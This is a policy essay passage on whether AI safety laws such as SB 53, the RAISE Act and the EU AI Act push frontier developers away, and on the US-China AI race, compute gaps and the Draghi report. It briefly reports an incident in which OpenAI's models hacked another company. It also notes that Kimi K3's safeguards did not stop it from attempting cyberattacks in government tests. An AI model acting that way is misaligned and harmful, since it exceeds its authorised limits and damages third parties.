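No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters, research or training, or to have stopped serving California or the EU, because of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the AI Act's duties on models. Developers have expanded in the places that regulate them.

OpenAI's hardware venture took 115,000 square feet of offices in San Francisco in November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect (Maxwell, 2026, *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture*). The city's office leasing was already close to a 30-year high by June, largely because of AI companies (The Real Deal, 2026, *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high*). AI companies accounted for 46% of American technology firms' demand for offices, with a quarter of it in one San Francisco district, according to an industry report cited in *AI is now nearly half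 of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026).

In July 2026, about three months after Hochul signed the final RAISE Act, Anthropic leased a 466,000-square-foot building in Manhattan. Its existing New York office had 15,000 square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). The lease is some evidence against the idea that a safety law scares developers away by signaling that a state is hostile to them. It is poor evidence that compliance is cheap, because the law would apply to Anthropic's sales in New York wherever the company had its offices.

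California has kept its share of leading AI companies too. In 2024, Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. *AI and California's Future* (2026), by the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, counts 33 of the top 50 privately held ones. The two lists may not be identical, and a difference of one is not meaningful, but there is no sign of an exodus after Newsom signed SB 53.

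Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, three months after the AI Act's duties on models began to apply. But sales and support offices do not make Europe a centre of frontier research, and a company that sells in Europe needs staff there regardless of the law.

The companies' lobbying has also changed. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The law had not covered the incident that July in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. Two months later Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin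 Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). OpenAI also negotiated over a California law on chatbots. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) presents this as a change in the company's approach to state rules. Companies may back a law for selfish reasons, such as shaping it before someone else does, but a company about to leave would have little reason to ask for stricter rules.

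These observations cover a short period. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, the Commission has had enforcement powers for four, and the RAISE Act does not apply until January. The boom in AI investment could also hide a small deterrent effect, because a company that grows tenfold in California might have grown elevenfold without the law, and companies rarely announce that they decided to hire a team somewhere else. The evidence rules out a rapid exodus in response to light rules, but not a slow drift, and it does not show how developers would respond to a licensing system.

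### Meta and the Code of Practice

Meta came closest to open defiance when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the AI Act, and would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe.

The Act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the Code. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's guidelines, which let a company that has not signed show that it complies by comparing its measures with the Code's. Such a company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what the company does. Meta has nevertheless stayed in the EU market.

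Musk's xAI, one of the EU's sharper critics, signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, which contains the frontier safety rules. It said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions overreach. Other developers may feel the same, but those that signed all three chapters had no need to say which one bothered them most.

### What decides location

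Companies do leave California, but the reasons they give seldom involve AI safety. heise online's *Missing Link* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved to Texas because of property prices and recruitment. SpaceX and X followed in 2024 after Musk objected to a law on what schools may tell parents about their children, though the article also mentions California's strict regulation in general. Buildremote's *9 Companies That Left California in 2026* names a housebuilder, a motorcycle maker, an agricultural biotechnology firm, a storage company and a quantum computing firm, none of which builds frontier models. The list is weak evidence, because Buildremote sells this kind of data and shows only five of the nine names.

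*Why California Is Bleeding Tech Jobs*, an opinion piece in The Daily Economy, is more pessimistic. It argues that California's concentration of talent and capital once outweighed its high taxes, restrictive housing rules and complex regulation, but that this advantage has shrunk. Its main evidence is the state's falling share of national technology jobs. That share is a better measure of a gradual shift away from the state than a list of departures, but it covers the whole technology industry and cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of house prices.

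Newsom credited California's lead to its research institutions, workforce and intellectual freedom. The Los Angeles Times points to the state's engineers, investors and existing technology companies as attractions, but notes that other states are courting the same businesses. These advantages reinforce one another. Researchers in San Francisco can change employers without moving house, and a company that leaves loses easy access to other companies' researchers. The Draghi report's figure on relocated European companies suggests that start-ups may be more willing to move in search of capital.

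Developers choose sites for data centres differently from offices, because data centres need electricity and land more than a pool of researchers. OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco but chose Abilene, Texas, for the first site of its Stargate data-centre project. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that unmet energy needs could force American developers to move abroad, and asked for an extra 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. Anthropic was also lobbying, and because it supports safety rules, it has a motive to blame something other than regulation. But Google, which was complaining about regulation at the time, also described energy as the main constraint on infrastructure. A government worried about losing training runs should probably address its electricity supply before reconsidering its safety laws.

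### Lessons from pollution rules

Economists have studied for decades whether strict pollution rules drive factories away. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed this research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and found that adopting ambitious rules before others do can have small, statistically significant negative effects on trade, employment, plant location and productivity in the short run. These effects are concentrated in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and they are small compared with other influences on location, such as transport costs, closeness to customers, the quality of local workers and the presence of related firms.

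Some individual studies found larger effects. Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that failed federal air-quality standards, and therefore faced stricter rules, with counties that met them. Between 1972 and 1987, the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. This difference-in-differences estimate exaggerates the national loss if factories moved from strict counties to lenient ones, because each job that moves adds two to the measured gap although the country has lost none. Hanna (2010) looked at moves abroad and found that the same air-pollution law led regulated American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

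Pollution rules should be easier to escape by moving than frontier safety rules are. A steelmaker can build a plant abroad and ship the steel back, because the rule applies to emissions from domestic plants and not to imported steel. A developer that sells its model in the EU has to comply with EU rules wherever it trained the model. If pollution rules cause only modest relocation, frontier safety rules should cause even less.

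There are three reasons for caution:

- The average effect may be the wrong one to look at. Frontier developers could resemble the heavy polluters, where the effects are concentrated, more than the typical manufacturer.
- A laboratory has less capital fixed in place than a steelworks. Its researchers can leave one at a time, and studies of where inventors move would detect that better than studies of plants.
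- There are very few frontier developers. A study of thousands of factories can show that relocation is rare, but for a country with one leading laboratory, a single departure would be a disaster.

### Products held back from Europe

Withheld products are the best evidence that European rules leave consumers worse off. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study the politics of AI regulation, note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. How well this supports the case against binding frontier AI regulation depends heavily on which law the companies blamed.

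| Product | What happened in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its wide international release | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Planned for mid-2024; a text-only version arrived in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Licence excluded EU developers from September 2024 | Mainly the GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in March 2025, five months after the American launch | Digital Markets Act |
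| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | Arrived in December 2025, after three months | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, after nearly three months | No specific law named |

Meta's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, are the most serious case. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release them in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's problem was how to train on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not the AI Act. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, which has nearly the same privacy law. So Meta was worried more about how EU regulators would apply the law than about what the law said. The licence let Europeans use finished products that contained the models, but European companies could not build on them. Meta kept the exclusion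 for Llama 4 in April 2025.

Apple blamed its five-month delay in releasing Apple Intelligence in Europe on the Digital Markets Act's requirement to make its systems work with competitors' products, which it said could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took this as an admission that Apple was using AI to shut out competitors. The delay affected Europeans less than its length suggests. The software update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones was also the first to support French, German, Italian and Spanish, so most Europeans would have had to wait for their own language anyway.

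None of these companies blamed a frontier safety rule. Most of the delays began before the AI Act's duties on models applied, so the Act could have caused them only if companies acted in anticipation. Since then, developers have been able to withhold models and blame the Act. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe on the same day as in the United States, five days after the duties took effect.

A 2025 survey suggests that smaller companies have had more trouble. According to Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of small European developers said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% said they had not. Nearly 60% of the European companies reported that regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of small American ones.

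The App Association, a trade group that lobbies for app developers, ran the survey. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of the group's funding came from Apple, which has its own dispute with the EU. Jones does not give the sample size. The 16-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points with 100 companies on each side, and about 4 points with 1,000. The respondents mostly blamed data handling and safety checks, and small app developers do not train frontier models, so the survey is better evidence about burdens on small firms than about frontier safety rules.

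### When companies comply worldwide and when they withdraw

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012. She argued that EU rules spread when the EU has a large market, strict standards and the capacity to enforce them, when the rules protect people who will not move away, such as consumers, and when a company cannot easily follow separate rules for the EU. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. They note that a company may instead decide that adapting costs too much and leave, as Google did in China when it refused to comply with censorship.

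Simple arithmetic shows which outcome to expect. Let M be the profit from offering a product in the EU and F the cost of meeting the rule there. The company can also apply the rule everywhere, at an extra cost W, or keep a separate European version, at an extra cost S. It offers the product in the EU if

M > F + the smaller of W and S.

If complying with a European rule worldwide costs a developer less than making a separate version for Europe, the developer applies the rule everywhere, which is known as the Brussels effect. If a separate version costs less, Europeans get their own version. If the European market is worth too little to justify either cost, the developer withholds the product from Europe.

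A rule might require a developer to spend $25 million on tests for dangerous abilities. The results hold for customers everywhere, so applying the rule worldwide would add almost no cost, and any developer that makes more than $25 million in Europe should comply and use the results worldwide. Another rule might make a phone company open its new assistant to competitors. If the changes cost $50 million, a separate European version adds $30 million, and applying the rule everywhere would cost $400 million in lost advantages, the company will release the assistant in Europe only if the assistant brings in more than $80 million there.

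M is the profit from that one product, not from the whole European business. Apple could hold back an AI feature and keep selling iPhones. Meta gave its Llama models away, so excluding European developers cost it little revenue. OpenAI could not withhold its main models from Europe without giving up most of what it earns there. Companies therefore withhold features far more often than they leave Europe, and a frontier developer's flagship model is among the products least likely to be withheld.

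Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the AI Act will set a global standard, at least soon. They expect governments to insist on their own rules for things like computing infrastructure and training data, because those governments treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. That seems right for rules that a company can follow in one country at a time, such as a mandatory six-month wait before release. A developer could wait in Europe and launch everywhere else, so the wait would not spread and Europeans would get each model six months late.

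## Whether safety rules would hand the lead to China

A developer that neither relocates nor leaves any market can still fall behind a foreign competitor, and many American politicians consider this the more serious worry. Republican senator Jim Banks told a Senate hearing in June 2026 that the nation leading in AI would set the terms of the world's economy and "command the high ground in military power", as Quaggin reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026).

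The argument is strongest if AI will soon do AI research. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become able to do most of the work of improving AI. Progress speeds up sharply, because it no longer depends on human researchers.
2. The leader's systems improve fastest, so even a small lead grows until nobody can close it.
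3. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating or missile defences that make nuclear deterrence useless.
4. It can then disarm its rivals cheaply and stay dominant.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one. If they are right, even a rule that delays developers by only a week is risky. China would have no reason to wait in return, since it wants the same lead and an American law cannot bind it.

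When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, David Sacks warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race. He used the warning to support a hands-off approach to regulation (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win this race the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if three premises hold:

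- A lead lasts, so that moving faster now produces an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase.
- Rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Arriving first brings more security than haste destroys.

Abiri rejects all three. The evidence is less one-sided than that, and much of it depends on how large the American lead is.

### The size of the lead

Two estimates put Chinese models months behind American ones. Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks and found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to late 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, tested DeepSeek's V4 on nine benchmarks in areas such as hacking, software engineering and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind.

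Percentage estimates make the race look much closer. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). The state-owned China Daily put it at about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)).

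Even if an American model leads a Chinese one by only a small percentage on a benchmark, the Chinese model may take a long time to catch up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those are percentages of a chess-style rating with an arbitrary zero point. If the top model's rating is about 1,300, a 9.3% lead means that voters prefer it about 67 times in 100, and a 1.7% lead about 53 times in 100. People who ask everyday questions may barely notice the difference between two models, even if only one of them can do a day's work for a programmer.

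How Kimi K3 compares with the leading American models depends on the test. It beat them in a ranking of website coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. A week later, British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while those models did so for an average of 20 flaws. These tests were preliminary and covered a single skill, but hacking matters more to national power than website design does.

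Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one general index in July to ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that the gap narrowed in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January. This is only indirect evidence about China and the United States, but Chinese companies make some of the best open models. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model when it came out. Other evidence suggests the gap could widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because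 of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). A lead of four to nine months fits most of this evidence, though none of the comparisons includes unreleased models.

The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that China's share had been falling. China cannot quickly close the gap with domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, China's main chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China does have more electricity than the United States, which *Time* magazine suggests could become critical if China gets more chips.

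RAND's Lennart Heim, cited by Abiri, estimates that American companies have roughly ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. If the compute used for frontier training grows fivefold a year, a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of about 17 months. The gap between American and Chinese models is only about half that. One reason is that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI points out, so national totals exaggerate the American advantage in training. Chinese developers also learn from published research and from American models.

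### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri has good evidence that AI capabilities spread quickly. The price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell 280-fold in two years. About two thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

This evidence shows that rivals soon match any particular model, but not that they catch the leader, who has usually built a better one by then. American companies stayed four to 14 months ahead for three years while everything on Abiri's list was happening.

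The value of such a rolling lead depends on what AI turns out to be. Alexander argued in an earlier essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, that nobody really won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors got rich, but every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Stealth bombers were more typical, since America's rivals had slightly worse planes. He thinks AI will resemble the bombers unless it starts improving itself so fast that a six-month lead becomes a lead of thousands of years.

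Alexander argues that it is inconsistent to dismiss the danger of losing control of AI because it is an ordinary technology and then say that safety work would lose an all-important race. This criticism does not apply to people like Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who expect extraordinary AI and also take its dangers seriously.

Even rapid self-improvement might not give the first country a permanent lead. A commenter on *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* pointed out that a later starter whose AI improves faster will eventually overtake the leader. If the leader's capability grows by 10% a month and a rival starts six months later but grows by 12%, the rival catches up about three years after the leader began. This would matter little if the leader could use those three years to disarm the rival or buy up all the chips, as the commenter partly conceded.

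The first premise is therefore doubtful for ordinary AI but plausible for AI that rapidly improves itself. Nobody knows how likely such AI is, so the premise is too uncertain to settle the argument alone.

### A tenfold advantage becomes 9.8-fold

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander allows 2% for present and likely future safety rules, which would reduce America's tenfold compute advantage over China to about 9.8 times (10/1.02). If the true figure is five times his estimate, or 10%, the advantage would still be about 9.1 times.

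He compares this with the effect of chip exports, using forecasts for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China that year. It would add ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the government also allowed direct sales of advanced chips.

| Change | American advantage in compute | Increase in training costs with the same effect | Time lost at fivefold annual growth |
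|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules, Alexander's estimate | From 10 to 9.8 | 2% | 4.5 days |
| Safety rules, five times his estimate | From 10 to 9.1 | 10% | 22 days |
| Smuggling | From 31 to 10 | 210% | 8 months |
| Smuggling and direct sales | From 31 to 2 | 1,450% | 20 months |

The comparison is rough because the chip figures cover what each country adds in a year, while the tenfold advantage covers all the chips each country owns. The full 8 or 20 months would be lost only if the same pattern continued for several years. Some of the extra chips would also go to Chinese shops and banks instead of laboratories. Still, safety rules would have to triple the cost of training to do as much damage as the smuggling.

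American policy has since moved towards direct sales. The administration allowed H200 sales in December 2025, too late to affect Epoch AI's end-of-year figure. How far these sales shrink the lead depends on how many of the chips reach Chinese developers. Ahmed still listed export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories in November 2026, so the shortage had evidently not ended. Smuggling also still matters. Epoch AI found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. That is less than a third of what Anthropic spends on compute in three months, but it could be enough for several Chinese training programmes.

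As a rule of thumb, at fivefold annual growth, each doubling of China's compute shortens the American lead by about 157 days.

Krishnan, who thinks the 2% is too low, believes safety rules would be disastrous if three things were all true: AI improves itself, the race with China is close, and the rules slow American companies significantly. He does not claim that current proposals would slow them that much. Alexander concedes that the race argument could become relevant later, if legislators demand much stricter rules at about the time China solves its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. A licensing system that delayed each model for months could meet Krishnan's third condition sooner.

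### Opposing safety rules while selling chips

Alexander says some of the loudest opponents of safety regulation don't take their own argument seriously, because they call a 1% or 2% cost a gift to China while supporting chip sales that would help China far more. His main example is Sacks, who opposed safety rules and worked to loosen export controls. Krishnan disagrees with most of Alexander's conclusion, but agrees that some of these people argue in bad faith and thinks chip embargoes are probably a good idea.

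Supporters of exports have three main replies:

- Selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology and gives it less reason to build its own. Alexander answers that China has wanted to make its own chips for years and would use both.
- A shortage teaches Chinese engineers to do more with less. Abiri, who has no wish to deregulate, finds this convincing and cites a study in which chip companies affected by the controls spent more on research. But the research budgets of chip companies say little about AI laboratories. Alexander sees no evidence that Chinese models use compute more efficiently, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described access to chips as his biggest obstacle.
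- A very large American lead might frighten China into making chips its top priority. Alexander finds this too clever. Anyone who wants to keep the lead small has no reason to complain that safety rules might shrink it.

The first reply is the best of them because it could be consistent with opposing safety rules, but it is hard to find a timescale on which chip exports are harmless and a transparency law is dangerous. To someone who cares mostly about whose chips and software the world will use in 20 years, a few days' delay to a new model hardly matters. If the race will be over in two or three years, the delay matters more, but the exported chips will help China at once, and dependence on American chips will have little time to do any good.

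The argument is not wrong just because some of its supporters are hypocritical. Anthropic has backed both tighter export controls and safety laws, a consistent position for anyone worried about both China and AI.

### How China regulates its own developers

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sacks wrote in a post that Abiri quotes that Biden's AI order had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. He added, "Obviously not". China already had binding rules on generative AI by then, and the United States had no comparable federal law.

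China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must file information about their algorithms, pass a security assessment and ensure that their output respects "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to those they sample should be acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

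These rules have held up products. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August. Abiri takes this example from the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed" and cites Chinese media that blamed them for the roughly six-month delay. That is about three times as long as Europeans waited for Google's Bard. But the rules were not final for most of that time, so some of the delay came from uncertainty about what they would require.

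China's approvals became quicker once the system was running. Eleven companies had cleared the process by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri says most leading models were approved within weeks once the paperwork was standardised.

The regulator also softened the rules before they took effect, dropping a plan to license every service in advance and an unrealistic demand that all output be true. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China is strategically lenient with its AI companies, and that this may give them a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Her view can be reconciled with Ó hÉigeartaigh's, because the Chinese government is strict about political content, which threatens its own power, and can be more relaxed about things that mostly worry other people. Outsiders have to infer the government's intentions from speeches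 and successive drafts, as Abiri acknowledges, so neither Zhang nor Ó hÉigeartaigh can prove much about motive.

So Chinese developers face substantial regulation, but their main duties concern what a chatbot may say to the Chinese public. Testing a model for political content doesn't show whether it would help someone make biological weapons. When British and American officials tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyberattacks. Chinese rules therefore weaken the claim that only Western companies face delays, but people who make the race argument are mostly right that China isn't taking on the burden of frontier safety.

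### Whether arriving first makes a country safer

The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody has seen a country win this race. A lead certainly has some value. If American companies can build a model that finds software flaws, and China needs another seven months to build one, the companies have seven months to repair their own systems. But they benefit only if they withhold the model while they make the repairs, which a safety rule might require. If they release it at once, or if others copy it, their enemies get that ability sooner.

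Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States might lose the race anyway, or humanity might lose control of the AI. The attempt might also start a war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and each side could misjudge the balance of power. They think a deliberate attack on a rival's AI programme is fairly unlikely as long as leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligent AI. If he is right, the winner could not safely disarm its rivals, and getting there first would be worth much less than the dominance doctrine assumes.

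To weigh the risk of losing the race against the risk of an accident, suppose that when decisive AI arrives, the United States is equally likely to be anywhere from 14 months ahead of China to four months behind. Its chance of being first is then 14/18, or about 78%. Each day that a rule delays American developers lowers that chance by about 0.18 percentage points.

Suppose also that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster. The United States then gets a good outcome only if it wins the race and its AI is safe. A rule is worth having if it raises the chance of safety by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of winning.

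| Research time lost | American chance of being first | Safety needed if it would have been 90% | Safety needed if it would have been 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 90% | 60% |
| 5 days | 76.9% | 91.1% | 60.7% |
| 30 days | 72.3% | 96.8% | 64.5% |
| 90 days | 61.3% | Impossible | 76.1% |

A rule that causes a five-day delay, roughly Alexander's estimate, needs to improve safety only slightly to be worthwhile. A rule that causes a 90-day delay could not be worthwhile if AI had a 90% chance of being safe without it, even if the rule removed all remaining danger. It would be worth considering if that chance were only 60%.

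The starting numbers are invented, but they show where people disagree. Believing that AI is very likely to be safe and that Chinese dominance would be catastrophic is a good reason to oppose long delays, but not to oppose a transparency law. The calculation also assumes that a safe Chinese AI would be no better than an unsafe American one. This is the most favourable assumption for the race argument, and many people would prefer the safe Chinese AI. If a Chinese victory were half as good as an American one, with the same 90% chance of safety, the 30-day rule would only need to raise the chance that American AI is safe to 93.4%.

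Some object that small delays matter more when the lead is thin. This is true if the two countries are sure to finish close together. A five-day delay is about 2% of a seven-month lead but a sixth of a one-month lead. If everyone knew that the gap would be under a month, the United States might reasonably refuse a rule that it could easily accept today. But a lead that thin would also matter less in most futures, because China would have nearly the same AI a few weeks later. Anyone who thinks the last few days would be decisive has to expect AI to improve itself rapidly, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it.

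### Whether the two countries want the same thing

The race argument assumes that China is also racing to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this in the paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) also conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race. They fear that an American rush to superintelligence could provoke China into racing. Alexander thinks China's plan is to stay one or two years behind on models and win by putting AI into factories, drones and public services.

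However, Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Alibaba's chief executive has made human-level AI the company's main objective, according to a report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Krishnan notes that Liang Wenfeng also believes in superintelligence and that the Chinese government has often moved huge amounts of money quickly when it saw an opportunity. He therefore thinks it unwise to rely on China's current lack of interest. That seems right for a policy that would take years to reverse, but the case for a disclosure law does not depend on China remaining uninterested.

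If adoption matters more than having the best model, the American lead in models is a poor guide to who is winning. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the United States, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. CAISI's tests give this some support. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, though its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. However, Krishnan finds Chinese AI products less polished than the models behind them.

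If the race with China is over adoption, people worried about losing it should pay more attention to badly designed application rules and less to frontier safety rules, except those that delay a model's release. Hospitals and small businesses do not have to assess models for dangerous superintelligence, but they may well have to comply with an application rule such as Colorado's, which Alexander says could discourage some users from adopting AI at all.

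### The talks of September and November 2026

The claim that China would never slow down in return had its first serious test in the autumn of 2026. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. After the summit, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

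Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

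These meetings make it harder to say that China will not discuss limits, and China has its own reasons to want some. In September its state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system and named Claude and GPT as tools that could help people exploit software flaws. But the same fear gives China a reason to catch up, and it has long opposed international rules that might contain its progress.

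Neither government is known to have promised to train models more slowly, test them before release or let the other side check. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would not limit frontier model development. An incident channel could help each side learn about accidents, but it would give neither much information about what the other is building. The talks are therefore weak evidence that China would match an American safety rule, and no evidence that it would match a slowdown.

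A rule that delays developers by a few days does not depend on China matching it, unlike a limit on the growth of capabilities such as the one in the draft SAFE AI Act. To negotiate such a limit, the US government would also need a way to keep its own commitment, and no law lets it limit how fast its developers advance.

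## The Draghi report and the loosening of European AI rules

Opponents of binding AI rules usually warn of competition from China and point to Europe as an example to avoid. For the claim about Europe, they most often cite the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report by Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy and former president of the European Central Bank. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had asked him to examine the EU's competitiveness. He delivered the report in September 2024 in two parts, a strategy and a much longer volume on particular industries and policies.

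### What Draghi blamed

Draghi's use of the word "competitiveness" largely avoids Krugman's objections to it. Draghi rejected the idea of a zero-sum fight over market share and made faster productivity growth the goal. European labour productivity climbed from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, but has since fallen below 80%. He attributed most of the growing gap to digital technology. Outside the main computing and communications industries, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the United States between 2000 and 2019 and by 0.6% in the ten EU countries with suitable data. He thought the true difference for the whole EU was close to zero.

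He gave several reasons for Europe's weak growth, in technology and elsewhere:

| Problem | One of Draghi's figures |
|---|---|
| Capital | The EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital, the United States 52% |
| Energy | EU companies pay two to three times the American price for electricity |
| Skills | The EU produces about 850 science and engineering graduates a year per million people, the United States more than 1,100 |
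| Fragmented single market | Remaining barriers between member states cost around 10% of potential GDP |
| Regulation | More than 60% of EU companies see it as an obstacle to investment |

Regulation is one of at least five problems, and the only one for which the figure in the table measures opinion. Draghi named finance, skills and access to a large single market as the three weaknesses that Europe urgently had to fix in AI, cloud and quantum computing. Regulation was part of the market access problem, mainly because national rules differ.

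The causes overlap, though. Draghi thought Europe had little venture capital partly because its start-ups had less use for it. Expanding across countries with different rules is hard, so ambitious companies often raise money and grow in the United States instead. If he is right, regulation causes some of the capital shortage, although more through inconsistent national rules than through strict European ones.

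### What the technology figures can show

Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators "active in digital networks", or about ten regulators per country. In the longer volume, the regulator count appears in the chapter on telecoms, after examples such as national rules on wiretapping and emergency calls. It is good evidence that a phone company has to deal with too many authorities, but it has little to do with frontier developers, because only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). The count of laws also gives a minor law the same weight as the AI Act.

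Draghi also compared how much the EU and the US legislate, though he warned that the two systems are hard to compare directly. The EU passed about 13,000 acts between 2019 and 2024, while the US Congress enacted about 3,500 pieces of legislation and passed 2,000 resolutions. Only about 2,900 of the EU acts were legislative. Most of the others were detailed measures of the kind that US agencies issue, and the US total excludes agency rules.

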